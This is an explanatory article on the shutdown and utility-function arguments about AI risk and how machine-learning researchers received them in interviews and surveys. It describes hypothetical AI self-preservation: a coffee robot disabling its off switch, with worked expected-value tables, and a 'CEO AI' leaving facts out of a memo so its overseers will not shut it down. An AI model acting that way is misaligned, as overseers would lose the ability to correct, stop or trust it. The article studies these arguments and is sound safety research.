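# Presenting AI shutdown and utility-function arguments to researchers in other fields: how they are received and why communication fails

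## The two arguments and the assumptions they make

Much of the concern about controlling advanced artificial intelligence (AI) goes back to two short arguments. The shutdown argument is that a system pursuing almost any goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal once it is off. The utility-function argument is that one can treat a capable AI system as maximising a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, so an error in the function leads to harm. Neither argument depends on the machine being conscious, angry or ambitious.

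Stephen Omohundro, the computer scientist who set out both arguments in 2008, recalled in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016) that he had expected people to agree and start looking for safe designs. Instead, some listeners stood up, red in the face, and screamed objections, though his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with the logic.

### The shutdown argument

Omohundro made the case in *The basic AI drives* (2008) and in a ten-minute talk whose transcript appeared as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). By an intelligent system he meant one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever that goal is and however the system works inside. His example was a chess robot. An unplugged robot plays no more chess, so any plan that ends with it unplugged scores very badly by its own measure, and it has a reason to prevent that even if nobody programmed it to fear death. The same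 reasoning gives it a reason to acquire resources, to copy itself and to stop anyone from changing its goal. Omohundro called these tendencies drives and defined a drive as a tendency that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted", which is a much weaker claim than saying it is inevitable. He also allowed exceptions, such as a system with the perverse goal of turning itself off.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, put the idea more carefully in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis holds that many different final goals give reasons for the same subgoals, those that raise the chance of success "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations". His first example is self-preservation. He claimed only that an agent whose goal extends some way into the future would care about its survival "to some degree" and under "a fairly wide range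 of conditions". Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge like hunger. He pointed out that most people have good reason to file a tax return, though nobody has a drive to do it. He also noted that software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any particular copy if something with the same goal carries on.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Corrigibility* (2015), turned the argument into a design problem. They define a corrigible system as one that tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and preserves their control when it modifies itself or builds other systems. They note that it is easy to make a simple program stop at the press of a button, but that problems start when a system has enough autonomy and general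 intelligence to consider disabling the shutdown code, blocking the button or talking the programmers out of pressing it.

The worry has since entered general engineering guidance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes interruptibility among its principles, partly because a sufficiently capable agent may resist shutdown to preserve its goals. Interruptibility means that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent at any point.

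The version most people remember comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?* (Scientific American, 2016), he imagined a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee. He argued that the robot would want to go on existing because it can't fetch coffee if it's dead, not because that wish is innate or was put there by people. It would therefore have a strong incentive to disable its off switch, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere.

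### The utility-function argument

This argument has two steps, and a listener can balk at either.

One step comes from economics. A utility function gives each outcome a number, and an ideal agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility (the sum of each possible outcome's utility times its probability). Omohundro relied on the expected utility theorem, under which an agent must behave as if it maximised the expectation of some such function, or else be open to losing resources and getting nothing it values in return. His example was an agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will drive in circles and never be better off by its own preferences. Markets and evolution remove such habits only where a competitor is already exploiting them. Omohundro argued that an AI system able to rewrite itself would look for every possible weakness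 and remove it wherever doing so took few enough resources, and that at the limit it would behave like the rational agent in an economics textbook.

The theorem concerns only behaviour. A system can act as if it maximises a utility function without having one written down anywhere inside it. Omohundro went further than the theorem when he said that self-improving systems would have good reason to make their utility functions explicit in order to protect them better.

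The other step concerns what the function leaves out. In *Of myths and moonshine* (2014), Russell described a system optimising a function of n variables where the objective depends on only k of them. Such a system will "often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. Suppose the coffee robot's objective includes only delivery time, and the robot can save time by passing closer to people in the corridor. The objective doesn't reward keeping a distance, so the best route leaves none. If distance didn't affect delivery time, the robot would have no reason to increase or reduce it, which is why Russell's claim needs the word "often". The dangerous variables are those that people value, that the objective omits, and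 that the system can trade for something the objective includes.

The two arguments appear side by side in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* (2017), and presenters often run them together, but they support different claims. An error in the objective is an ordinary bug as long as somebody can stop the machine and fix it. Soares and colleagues observed in 2015 that people could do this with the AI systems of the day, but the shutdown argument gives a reason to doubt that this will last. The shutdown argument also needs much less theory, since it can be made with the example of a chess robot that has a goal and a plug, without the expected utility theorem. Conversely, Nayebi (2026) presents corrigibility as attractive precisely because it does not require anyone to specify all of human value.

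A machine-learning researcher will interpret "utility function" using the field's own terms, which need to be distinguished. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, lists value, objective, loss and reward functions as equivalents of utility functions. That is reasonable in a paper about the difficulty of writing down any formal goal, but it causes confusion in the two arguments here. A loss function measures the error that training reduces; in a language model, this is roughly how badly the model predicts the next word. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, reward is a number that the training procedure uses to adjust the system's behaviour. Training produces a policy, which is the rule, usually a trained network, by which the system chooses actions. Nothing guarantees that a policy will keep pursuing the reward that shaped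 it, or pursue anything at all. The utility function in the argument describes what the finished system's choices maximise, if they maximise anything.

### The coffee robot in numbers

The standard formal model for a problem like the robot's is a Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step.

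Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee and 0 otherwise, and there is a 2% chance that somebody switches it off on the way. If it simply proceeds, its expected reward is 0.98. If it disables the switch first, it removes that risk but delivers the coffee one step later. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward that arrives one step later is worth 0.99 times as much, so disabling the switch is worth 0.99, which is 0.01 more than proceeding.

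That margin is easy to reverse. With a discount factor of 0.97, disabling the switch is worth 0.97, and leaving it alone is better. Leaving it alone is also better if the discount factor stays at 0.99 and the designers impose a penalty of 0.05 for disabling, which lowers the value of disabling to 0.94. But if the chance of shutdown rises to 10%, disabling is better again, even with the penalty.

| Chance of shutdown | Discount factor | Penalty | Proceed | Disable | Better choice |
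|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.99 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 | disable |
| 2% | 0.97 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.97 | proceed |
| 2% | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.94 | proceed |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.94 | disable |

If p is the chance of shutdown, γ the discount factor and c the penalty, then proceeding is worth 1 − p and disabling is worth γ − c. Disabling is therefore better exactly when p > (1 − γ) + c, meaning that the risk of shutdown exceeds the loss from delay plus the penalty. If the loss and the penalty are both zero, any risk is enough. Russell had this case in mind in the 2019 *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, where he let the chance of shutdown be "however small". If there is any loss or penalty, an arbitrarily small chance of shutdown is no longer enough.

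This offers little reassurance, because p changes with the situation. The 2% risk applies to an ordinary morning. When the robot detects its owner walking towards the switch, p is close to 1, so proceeding is worth almost nothing, while disabling the switch (if there is still time) is worth 0.94. The small penalty therefore fails to protect the switch when the owner needs to use it.

Compensating the robot for being shut down is no easier. At a 2% risk of shutdown and a discount of 0.99, the robot still prefers to disable its off switch if the compensation is below 0.5. If the compensation is above 1, the robot values shutdown more than coffee and has a reason to provoke it. Compensation that works at any level of risk must be between 0.99 and 1. Soares and colleagues proved the general form of both failures.

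*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a counterpart of the coffee robot. An agent in a small grid earns 50 points for reaching a goal and loses 1 for every step. The direct path passes through a cell that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends, and a button off that path disables the freezing. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) reports that an agent scores 42 points in 8 steps if it takes the direct path and isn't frozen, and 38 points in 12 steps if it presses the button first. A frozen agent keeps losing points, down to about −100 if the episode runs to the limit of 100 steps. In that case the direct path has an expected score of roughly −29, so pressing the button improves the expected score by about 67 points. Pressing it gives the higher expected score whenever the chance of freezing is above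 about 3%.

### What the calculation assumes

The result depends on five assumptions: a fixed goal, planning at run time, knowledge of the switch, an easy way to disable it, and no stronger competing goal. A listener may reject any of them, and may be right to do so for a particular system.

A robot with a fixed goal values delivering the coffee at 1 whatever anyone does, so someone reaching for the off switch gives it no information about whether the delivery is a good idea. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues dropped this assumption in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). Their robot aims to maximise what a human values but is uncertain what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and let the human stop it. Suppose the robot assigns a 90% chance to the coffee being welcome (worth 1 to the owner) and a 10% chance to its being harmful (worth −1). Acting at once has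 an expected value of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Waiting for an owner who stops only the harmful delivery has an expected value of 0.9, so the robot does better by letting the owner switch it off.

This result depends on the owner's judgement. If the owner makes the wrong call with probability e, waiting is worth 0.9 − e, so bypassing the switch is again the better choice when the owner errs more than one time in ten. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) contains the related result that, when the human is imperfectly rational, uncertainty about the human's preferences is necessary but not sufficient for the robot to leave the switch alone.

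A robot that plans at run time compares courses of action and picks the best. A trained policy may instead repeat whatever training reinforced, in which case the question is whether training ever reinforced interfering with the switch. This can depend on the learning algorithm. Leike and colleagues, drawing on work by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, consider interruptions that override the agent's action instead of freezing it in place. Q-learning estimates the value of the best available actions regardless of what the agent actually did, so the overrides give it no reason to avoid interruption. Policy-gradient methods learn from what actually happened, including the interruptions, so without modification the overrides can give them a reason to avoid interruption.

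The system must also know what the switch is. Çağatan and Zhao, in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), ran the off-switch grid with language models, which received the map and the available moves but no description of the objective or the rewards. One of them, Qwen3-235B-Thinking, reached the top of the hidden safety score. But it had mistaken the interruption cell for an item to collect, walked straight into it and, after the shutdown, concluded that it must have picked the item up. Its compliance is therefore no evidence of how a system that understands the switch would behave.

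The argument assumes that the agent has an easy way to disable its off switch. In the coffee robot example, this takes one step and always succeeds. Engineers can change that. The Singapore Consensus recommends building shutdown mechanisms that operate outside the agent's reasoning loop, as system-level privileges, which would make the assumption false. Researchers separately dispute whether it would stay false for a much more capable system.

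Most of the disagreement is probably about the last assumption, that nothing else the system cares about outweighs the coffee. Thorstad points out in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) that an agent may have many goals, including respect for human preferences. Staying on can help with one goal without serving the whole set, so one would have to say what the other goals are and how much they weigh. In the formula, concern for the owner's wishes is part of c, as the penalty is, and the shutdown argument alone does not determine its size. If the concern is worth a twentieth of a coffee, the system will still disable the switch when the owner reaches for it, but if it is worth a whole coffee, disabling the switch is not the better choice at any level of risk.

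There is some reason to expect the weight to be substantial in a general-purpose assistant. *Fetch The Coffee!*, a forum post written in response to Russell's debate with LeCun, contrasts such an assistant with a purpose-built coffee trolley, whose programmers have hard-coded its goal and which is about as dangerous as industrial machinery. An assistant that can act on "fetch the coffee" without special training has to work out whose coffee, how much, whether frozen coffee counts and why a photograph of a cup will not do. On this view, it would be strange for a system to get all that right and then count a delivery that kills someone as a success. Commenters replied that the system's real goal would be something like satisfying requests, and that this goal could be wrong however well the system handled coffee. That reply is fair, but it moves the dispute to what training instils, which calculations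 about a toy robot cannot settle.

### Failing to follow the argument and rejecting a premise

Omohundro's list of the objections he met mixes misunderstandings of the argument with denials of its premises, which can sound much alike. Some listeners told him that he was "anthropomorphizing", or that the argument applied only to evolved or emotional systems. They misunderstood it, because the chess robot's reason for staying on is that it can't play chess when unplugged, which doesn't depend on evolution or emotion. Anyone who objects that "Economics doesn't describe intelligence" is instead denying the step from capability to expected-utility maximisation. Someone can understand the theorem and still doubt that trained networks come to conform to it.

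People who reject the arguments can also understand them. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Responsible Intelligent Systems at Utrecht University, restates Omohundro's reasoning recognisably (the goal justifies the means, so anything in the way of winning at chess is under threat) but rejects it as misguided. That verdict is reasonable for the chess programs people actually run. They search over legal moves, which don't include guarding the plug, so two of the five assumptions are false for them. LeCun, whom Russell had accused of missing the point, replied in the *Debate on Instrumental Convergence*, "It's not that I don't understand it", and named the premise he rejected, that designers would leave out the safeguards.

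A presenter needs to find the crux, a point on which changing a listener's mind would also change their conclusion. Going through the coffee robot example again, more slowly, may well help a listener who thought the argument was about emotions, but it won't help one who has followed the arithmetic and thinks that c is large.

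## How acceptance differs between subfields of machine learning: 97 interviews

Finding out which premise a listener rejects generally requires asking them. Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, did this by interviewing 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, and presented both arguments to nearly all of them. Gates and Maheen Shermohammed then counted the answers, partly to see whether some subfields are more receptive than others.

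According to *Interviews*, the project's index page, Gates chose 92 of the 97 interviewees at random from 2021 submissions to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the main machine learning conferences, and found the other five through recommendations. Only the choice of whom to email was random. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors replied, and thought this had tilted the sample towards friendly, sociable people who had time and liked talking about their work or wanted the fee. In the invitation, Gates asked about the benefits and risks of AI but didn't mention AI safety.

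The sample was also young, with a median age of about 30. Of the 97 interviewees, 38 were PhD students and only three were full professors, so the results are of little help to someone preparing to address senior academics.

### The "CEO AI" script

Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Gates talked through the decade from AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the deep learning boom in 2012, to GPT-3, a language model that could do some translation, coding and mathematics. Gates then asked when, if ever, there would be systems general enough to do every current human job, such as a "CEO AI" or a "scientist AI". Gates loosely called such systems AGI (artificial general intelligence). For the next questions, Gates assumed that such a system existed.

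In Gates's *Interview with cvgig* (2022), named after an anonymous interviewee's code name, Gates tells the imaginary CEO to maximise profits while trying not to run out of money, exploit people or cause side effects. Gates adds that people are bad at turning human values into mathematics that a system can optimise, and that this may get harder. In the alignment probe that follows, Gates asks what the interviewee thinks of the argument that a very intelligent system won't optimise quite what its designers had in mind, and adds "and this is dangerous". This is close to the second step of the utility-function argument, which is about what an objective leaves out, but doesn't address the first.

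In the scenario for the shutdown probe, the CEO AI must get human approval for its big plans by explaining them in a one-page memo. It notices that certain facts would lead the humans to shut it off, which would reduce profit, so it leaves them out. Gates stresses that nobody built self-preservation into it. The probe then presents the argument that a very intelligent system will have a reason to stop people from switching it off or restricting how it pursues its goals, again followed by "and this is dangerous".

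A researcher might agree that the CEO AI has a reason to edit the memo but expect the board to catch the edit. This researcher accepts that the incentive exists but not that it is dangerous, and can fairly call the whole argument invalid. The counts don't distinguish this researcher from one who thinks the incentive would never arise.

### How many accepted each argument

Of the 95 people who gave some answer to the alignment probe, 55 (58%) accepted the argument. Of the 91 who gave some answer to the shutdown probe, 55 (60%) accepted it. Some people accepted only one of the two arguments. Among the 68 academics who answered both probes, only 44% accepted both.

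These majorities depend on a counting rule. Sam Huang did most of the tagging of the transcripts, without blinding. Gates helped and made occasional corrections but didn't check every tag. The analysis counted people as accepting an argument if they called it valid at any point in the conversation, whatever else they said. Yet 58 people called the alignment argument invalid at some point, and 51 said the same of the shutdown argument. At least 18 of the 55 people counted as accepting the alignment argument must therefore have also called it invalid, and the same is true of at least 15 of the 55 for the shutdown argument. Under the opposite rule, where a single "invalid" counts as rejection, 61% reject the alignment argument and 56% reject the shutdown argument. The safest reading is that the researchers split about evenly and that many were ambivalent.

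### What the objectors said

Some researchers rejected the alignment argument because they expected the normal course of AI development to solve the problem, although the taggers used that label for a very mixed set of answers. Others said that:

- people have alignment problems too, which limits how much worse AI could make things;
- developers will test systems and catch faults before release;
- designers won't choose an objective that causes the problem;
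- alignment doesn't have to be perfect.

The two most common objections to the shutdown argument were that designers wouldn't write a loss function that gave an AI an incentive to avoid shutdown, and that humans or other AI systems would monitor it.

Most of these objections are about what engineers will do, and few deny that a badly directed optimiser would cause harm if nobody stopped it. In the coffee robot example, the objectors expect a large c (the weight of whatever counts against disabling the switch), or a switch that is hard to get around.

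A researcher who raises the objection about loss functions may mean that designers would add something to outweigh the incentive, which is a coherent reply. Or they may have misunderstood the argument, assuming that the incentive exists only if somebody puts it there, when the claim is that it arises without anyone adding it. Gates's wording may have encouraged researchers to talk about loss functions, since in one version of the script the CEO AI reasons about its "loss function".

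Asking about the arguments one at a time probably reduced support for the alignment argument. Gates (2022) combined them in a Stanford talk that June, *Researcher Perceptions of Current and Future AI*. Gates described a boat in a racing game that learned to circle for points instead of finishing the race, acknowledged that people normally fix such faults by trial and error, and then presented the shutdown argument as a reason why trial and error might stop working. An interviewee who answered the alignment question with "we'll test it" hadn't yet heard the shutdown argument.

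Another 17 people said that misuse was the bigger problem, and 11 that other large-scale risks were worse. Neither view conflicts with either argument.

### Three researchers' reasoning

In *Interview with cvgig*, a computational neuroscientist answered the alignment question with "Oh, I completely agree", and explained that no society or company could ever agree on what the objective should be. This is a political problem, and it would remain even if engineers could write down any objective perfectly. When Gates suggested that aligning an AI with even one person might be hard, the neuroscientist agreed and moved on to how little anyone understands of what these systems do inside.

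The neuroscientist responded differently to the shutdown probe, saying "It's very dependent on the objective function that you select". The neuroscientist found it "pretty ridiculous" that a company would have its robot CEO maximise profit and not happiness, but conceded that simple objectives go badly wrong in large systems. The neuroscientist compared this to adversarial examples, which are tiny changes to an image that make a network misread it. Gates replied that a planner with a reason to avoid shutdown is a somewhat different problem. The shutdown argument depends only on whether a CEO AI with a kinder objective would still have that reason, and the neuroscientist never addressed this. Tagging the response "valid" or "invalid" would leave out nearly all of this detail.

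Some researchers raised the problem without being prompted. In *Interview with David Duvenaud* (2022), Gates talked with a Toronto professor who estimated that he had spent 400 or 500 hours on AI safety research. The published transcript contains neither probe, and Duvenaud reached the subject through preferences. He described a system that has to act for a person whose real wishes it can never observe, since the person may be wrong, lying, or unable to put something important into words. If the person tells it to stop, it can obey, and then it will never do much beyond the obvious, or it can overrule them for their own good, as a parent might. Duvenaud saw no way around this dilemma. The same difficulty arises in the off-switch game when the owner makes mistakes, and it gives a system a reason to resist shutdown that doesn't depend on a crude goal like profit.

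A third researcher questioned whether GPT-3 had any goal to protect. The researcher said the model had learned from the writing of a vast number of people and seemed to contain as many personalities, so if one had a goal in the world, the others might prevent it from carrying out a plan. This objection to the assumption of a fixed goal was reasonable for GPT-3. But the same researcher thought the incoherence limited the model's abilities, which gives developers a reason to eliminate it.

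### The subfield table

Gates and Shermohammed assigned people to subfields twice, once from their Google Scholar profiles and websites and once from what they said in the interview. The table gives the percentage of each group who answered a probe but never called the argument valid. Group sizes are for the shutdown probe, and the groups for the alignment probe can differ by a person or two.

| Subfield | Alignment, web label | Shutdown, web label | Size | Alignment, interview label | Shutdown, interview label | Size |
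|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 57% | 47% | 19 | 62% | 50% | 14 |
| Natural language processing | 58% | 45% | 11 | 57% | 38% | 13 |
| Robotics | 38% | 50% | 8 | 20% | 60% | 5 |
| Theory | 56% | 44% | 16 | 44% | 50% | 16 |
| Reinforcement learning | 30% | 42% | 19 | 31% | 38% | 16 |
| Deep learning | 35% | 32% | 25 | 55% | 40% | 10 |
| Near-term safety | 18% | 29% | 17 | 17% | 17% | 6 |
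| Inference | 12% | 22% | 9 | – | – | – |

The numbers are too small to support an explanation based on the web labels. One such explanation would be that vision and language researchers are sceptical because they train networks against a fixed measure of error, while reinforcement learning researchers are less sceptical, at least about the alignment argument, because they have watched agents exploit a badly chosen reward.

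Take the largest contrast with vision on the shutdown argument. Nine of 19 vision researchers (47%) rejected it, against two of nine in inference (22%), a difference of 25 percentage points. The standard error of a difference between two proportions is

√(0.47 × 0.53 / 19 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 9) ≈ 0.18,

or 18 points. The difference is therefore about 1.4 standard errors, and a rough 95% interval for it runs from −10 to +60 points. If one more inference researcher had said no, the gap would have shrunk to 14 points.

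Across all subfields, 40% of those who answered rejected the shutdown argument. Gates and Shermohammed's full list has twelve subfields by web label, and the rejection rate in each is within about 1.1 standard errors of 40%. Differences this small are what one would expect if subfield had no effect, but they don't rule one out, because groups this size would reveal only a very large effect. The groups also overlap, with 171 memberships among at most 91 people, so the average researcher belongs to about two.

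The alignment column varies more. The gap between vision and inference is 45 points, with a standard error of about 16, but it is one of the widest among the 66 pairs that twelve subfields make. The rejection rate in near-term safety is about two standard errors below the overall rate of 42%. That isn't surprising, since the web label "near-term safety and related" also includes people who work on long-term AI safety.

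The ranking of subfields depends on whether researchers are labelled from the web or from their interviews. By web label, 35% of deep learning researchers reject the alignment argument, making the group one of the most accepting. By interview label, 55% reject it, which moves deep learning from ninth to third among the twelve most sceptical subfields. In robotics, rejection falls from 38% by web label to 20% by interview label. Vision stays near the sceptical end and near-term safety near the accepting end under both labels. Inference, the most receptive subfield in the table, has no usable group by interview label, so its result cannot be checked this way.

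Gates and Shermohammed trusted the web labels more because they thought the data was more regular and the tagger had more experience by then. They also noted that the two arguments' rejection rates correlated more strongly across subfields when the web labels were used (0.55 against 0.43). With about a dozen subfields, those correlations are practically the same, and choosing a classification because it gives neater results is risky. Gates later called the subfield results chaotic and told readers not to trust them, but still planned to approach more people in inference and reinforcement learning and fewer in vision and optimisation. That is harmless as a guess about where to send emails, but it would be a mistake to plan a talk to a vision group on the assumption that the audience will be hostile.

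Individuals differ far more than these averages do. Michael Littman, a well-known reinforcement learning researcher, was one of two interviewees who let Gates publish their transcripts under their own names. In a podcast from the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute, he said, "Programs are not in charge, they're programs" (Amii, 2025). He said this three years after the interview and wasn't answering either probe, but he doesn't sound much troubled by the shutdown argument, and he comes from one of the subfields Gates hoped to approach.

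### What else went with acceptance

Interviewees who believed AGI would arrive at some point were more likely to accept each argument. The rank correlation, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.28 for the alignment argument and 0.27 for the shutdown argument. Most of those who accepted the arguments expected AGI, but so did many who rejected them.

Expecting AGI shouldn't strictly affect whether someone accepts either argument, because both are about what highly intelligent systems would do, and a person can judge that without believing that anyone will build one. Some interviewees were therefore probably answering a broader question, such as whether this is worth worrying about. The link may also explain part of the scepticism among vision researchers. By web label, they were less likely to expect AGI (a correlation of −0.33), and by interview label, they were less likely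 to have heard of AI safety. If so, a presenter who spends the hour on the off switch won't address their doubts about whether AGI will be built.

Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people, but this could easily be due to chance. Using the interview labels, Gates and Shermohammed compared more than 360 pairs of background characteristics and answers. They found 17 with a p-value below 0.05, when about 18 would be expected by chance. The university result has a p-value of 0.002, but with that many comparisons, at least one value that low would appear about half the time even if there were no real relationships. Gates and Shermohammed warned that it wouldn't be fair to call these results significant. Whether someone worked in a university or a company made little difference.

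Of the interviewees, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% of AI alignment. Those who had were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments, but the association was weak (0.19 between having heard of AI safety and accepting the alignment argument). It could also run either way, since people who find an idea convincing may be more likely to remember its name. A more useful finding for presenters is that 30 of the 55 who accepted the alignment argument had never heard of AI alignment. They called the argument valid after a few minutes of discussion about an imaginary CEO, though they were speaking to a friendly interviewer and may not have held that view later.

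The interviews took place some months before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the most capable system mentioned in the script was GPT-3. Among the 22% who thought humanity would never develop AGI, the most common reason was that they couldn't see current progress leading to it. That reason has held up worst of anything in the data. The overall totals have probably changed too, because belief in AGI was correlated with acceptance of the arguments. The share of researchers who know the word "alignment" has probably also changed, and later surveys are a better guide to both. The objections about loss functions and oversight didn't depend on what GPT-3 could do, so presenters are still likely to hear them.

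### Five months later

At the end of July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, leaving out 11 who had agreed beforehand to share their transcripts, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it had led them to do something new at work.

Both were yes-or-no questions, so we can't tell from the 51% which way anyone's beliefs moved. People who had accepted the alignment argument were less likely to report a lasting effect (45%) than everyone else (60%). Some sceptics may have become less sceptical, and others may have come away with clearer reasons for their scepticism. There was also no comparison group, such as researchers who had spent an hour on another topic.

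Towards the end of the later interviews, Gates often asked whether the person had changed their mind about anything, and 24 of the 58 who answered said yes. That share is too high, because Gates tended to skip the question with people who seemed unmoved or frustrated. Saying yes had a correlation of 0.49 with reporting a lasting effect months later, and none of the 19 people who said no and replied to the follow-up had done anything new at work.

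Stated interest in working on alignment was a poor predictor of action. Thirteen interviewees expressed interest, though nearly all said they would first need to learn more or have a specific research problem or some incentive. None of them reported taking a new action at work. The 12 interviewees who did report one had either said no to alignment research or given no answer about it.

Some of the effect may have come from the interviewer. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* (2022), Gates compares the interviews to therapy, where the relationship affects how open people are, regardless of how strong the arguments are. Gates says it probably helped to be noticeably friendly, know a decent amount about AI and have a Stanford post. Reading the same script to a lecture hall might not produce the same 51%.

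## What larger surveys show, and how the question changes the answer

Few presenters can spend an hour with each listener, as Gates did with 97 researchers, so most will use surveys to estimate what their audience believes. Respondents in three published surveys of AI researchers answered different questions, so the results can all be right even though they seem to disagree. In one survey, half the respondents agreed that advanced AI systems will develop drives towards self-preservation and control. In another, the median respondent saw a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction or something comparably bad. In the third, only 3% named existential risk (extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe) as their greatest worry about AI.

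### Field's survey of 111 researchers

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) investigates why estimates of "P(doom)", the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe, range from almost zero to 99%. Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly people who had published at NeurIPS, and about 10% answered. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from a Cambridge fellowship that also funded the survey.

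Field used a language model to extract objections from 42 of Gates's interviews, then turned the top nine into survey statements. Respondents rated each one from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Four of the statements bear on the shutdown argument. The last three columns give each group's average rating.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
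| "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| "Self-preservation and control drives will spontaneously emerge in sufficiently advanced AIs" | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| "Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives" | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

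Academics and industry researchers were nearly as likely as safety researchers to expect self-preservation drives, but much more likely to think that people could turn the system off anyway. If that holds generally, a presenter who spends the whole talk arguing that a machine would have a reason to resist shutdown is making a point that half the audience already accepts.

The wording makes this less certain. The shutdown argument requires only a goal and a plan, not drives that "spontaneously emerge", so someone could understand the chess robot example and still disagree with the statement.

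The groups are also very small. Field's percentages for occupation fit a total of 86 people (57 academics, 14 in industry, eight safety researchers and seven others), not 111. Every average for the safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so that column probably comes from seven people. The gap between them and the academics on the off-switch statement is still about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap between academics and industry on the same statement could easily be due to chance.

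Field found that the answers formed two clusters. People in the "AI as controllable tool" cluster tend to think that future AI will have no goals of its own, that we can turn it off and that the risks are overstated, and they tend to prefer faster development. People in the "AI as uncontrollable agent" cluster tend to expect AI to have self-preservation drives and to think technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. The off-switch statement averaged 3.4 among respondents who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who never wanted it built.

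Field sorted beliefs, rather than people, into two groups. The diagram links two answers if their correlation is at least 0.25, and at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people hold beliefs from both groups. Since 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. That is a sensible position, and a presenter who divides the audience into two camps will miss it.

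### Does scepticism come from unfamiliarity?

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. For "instrumental convergence", 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it, and 21% knew it well or fairly well, which leaves about 16% who knew a little. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 21% as the share who "had heard of" the term. The correct share is the 37% who knew at least a little, plus those who had only heard of it.

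Respondents who knew the safety terms were less sceptical. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% agreed that we can always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the literature than from disagreeing with it.

Maybe, but there are at least three other explanations. One is that people who are already worried go and read about the subject. Another is that the safety researchers account for much of the difference. Their average of 1.29 means that none of the seven agreed, and the 15% is about four people out of 26. If all seven were among the 26, removing them leaves four out of 19, or 21%.

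The remaining explanation is self-selection. Suppose that researchers who know the safety literature and think little of it tend to ignore emails about AI safety. The sample would then contain informed people who worry and uninformed people who don't, so familiarity would correlate with concern even if the two were unrelated among researchers as a whole. Field acknowledges that sceptics may have been less likely to respond.

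People can also know an idea without knowing its name. In the same survey, 43% had at most heard of "empirical risk minimization", which is the textbook name for fitting a model by minimising its average error on the training data. Anyone who has trained a neural network in the usual way has done it. Similarly, more people agreed that self-preservation drives will emerge than knew even a little about "instrumental convergence".

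Field's reading test could in principle have separated cause from correlation, because chance decided who read what. Each respondent got one of four short texts:

- an excerpt from Russell's *Of myths and moonshine*, which contains the utility-function argument;
- Bill Joy's essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning mostly about other technologies;
- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*;
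- a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI, which didn't mention AGI or extinction and served as the baseline.

Respondents then rated the nine statements again. Their ratings had moved slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. Field found no clear difference in effect between the texts, though respondents liked Russell's excerpt best.

Only 87 people continued past the reading, so each text had about 22 readers. Ratings of this kind have a standard deviation of about 1.2, so a difference between two texts would have to be about a full point on the five-point scale to show up reliably in the second set of ratings. Comparing how much each person's ratings changed is more sensitive, but not enough to detect a small effect. It would be extraordinary for a five-minute passage to move people by a full point. The test therefore shows that no text had a huge effect,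 but it provides very little evidence about whether unfamiliarity causes scepticism. The result still gives presenters reason to doubt that an audience will be persuaded as soon as it hears the argument.

### Three per cent: the University College London survey

For *What are AI researchers worried about?* (2026), O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) instead let people answer in their own words. In June and July 2024 they invited 99,516 people who had written recent AI preprints, and they analysed 4,260 completed surveys. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, while the completed surveys they analysed came from 4.3% of those invited.

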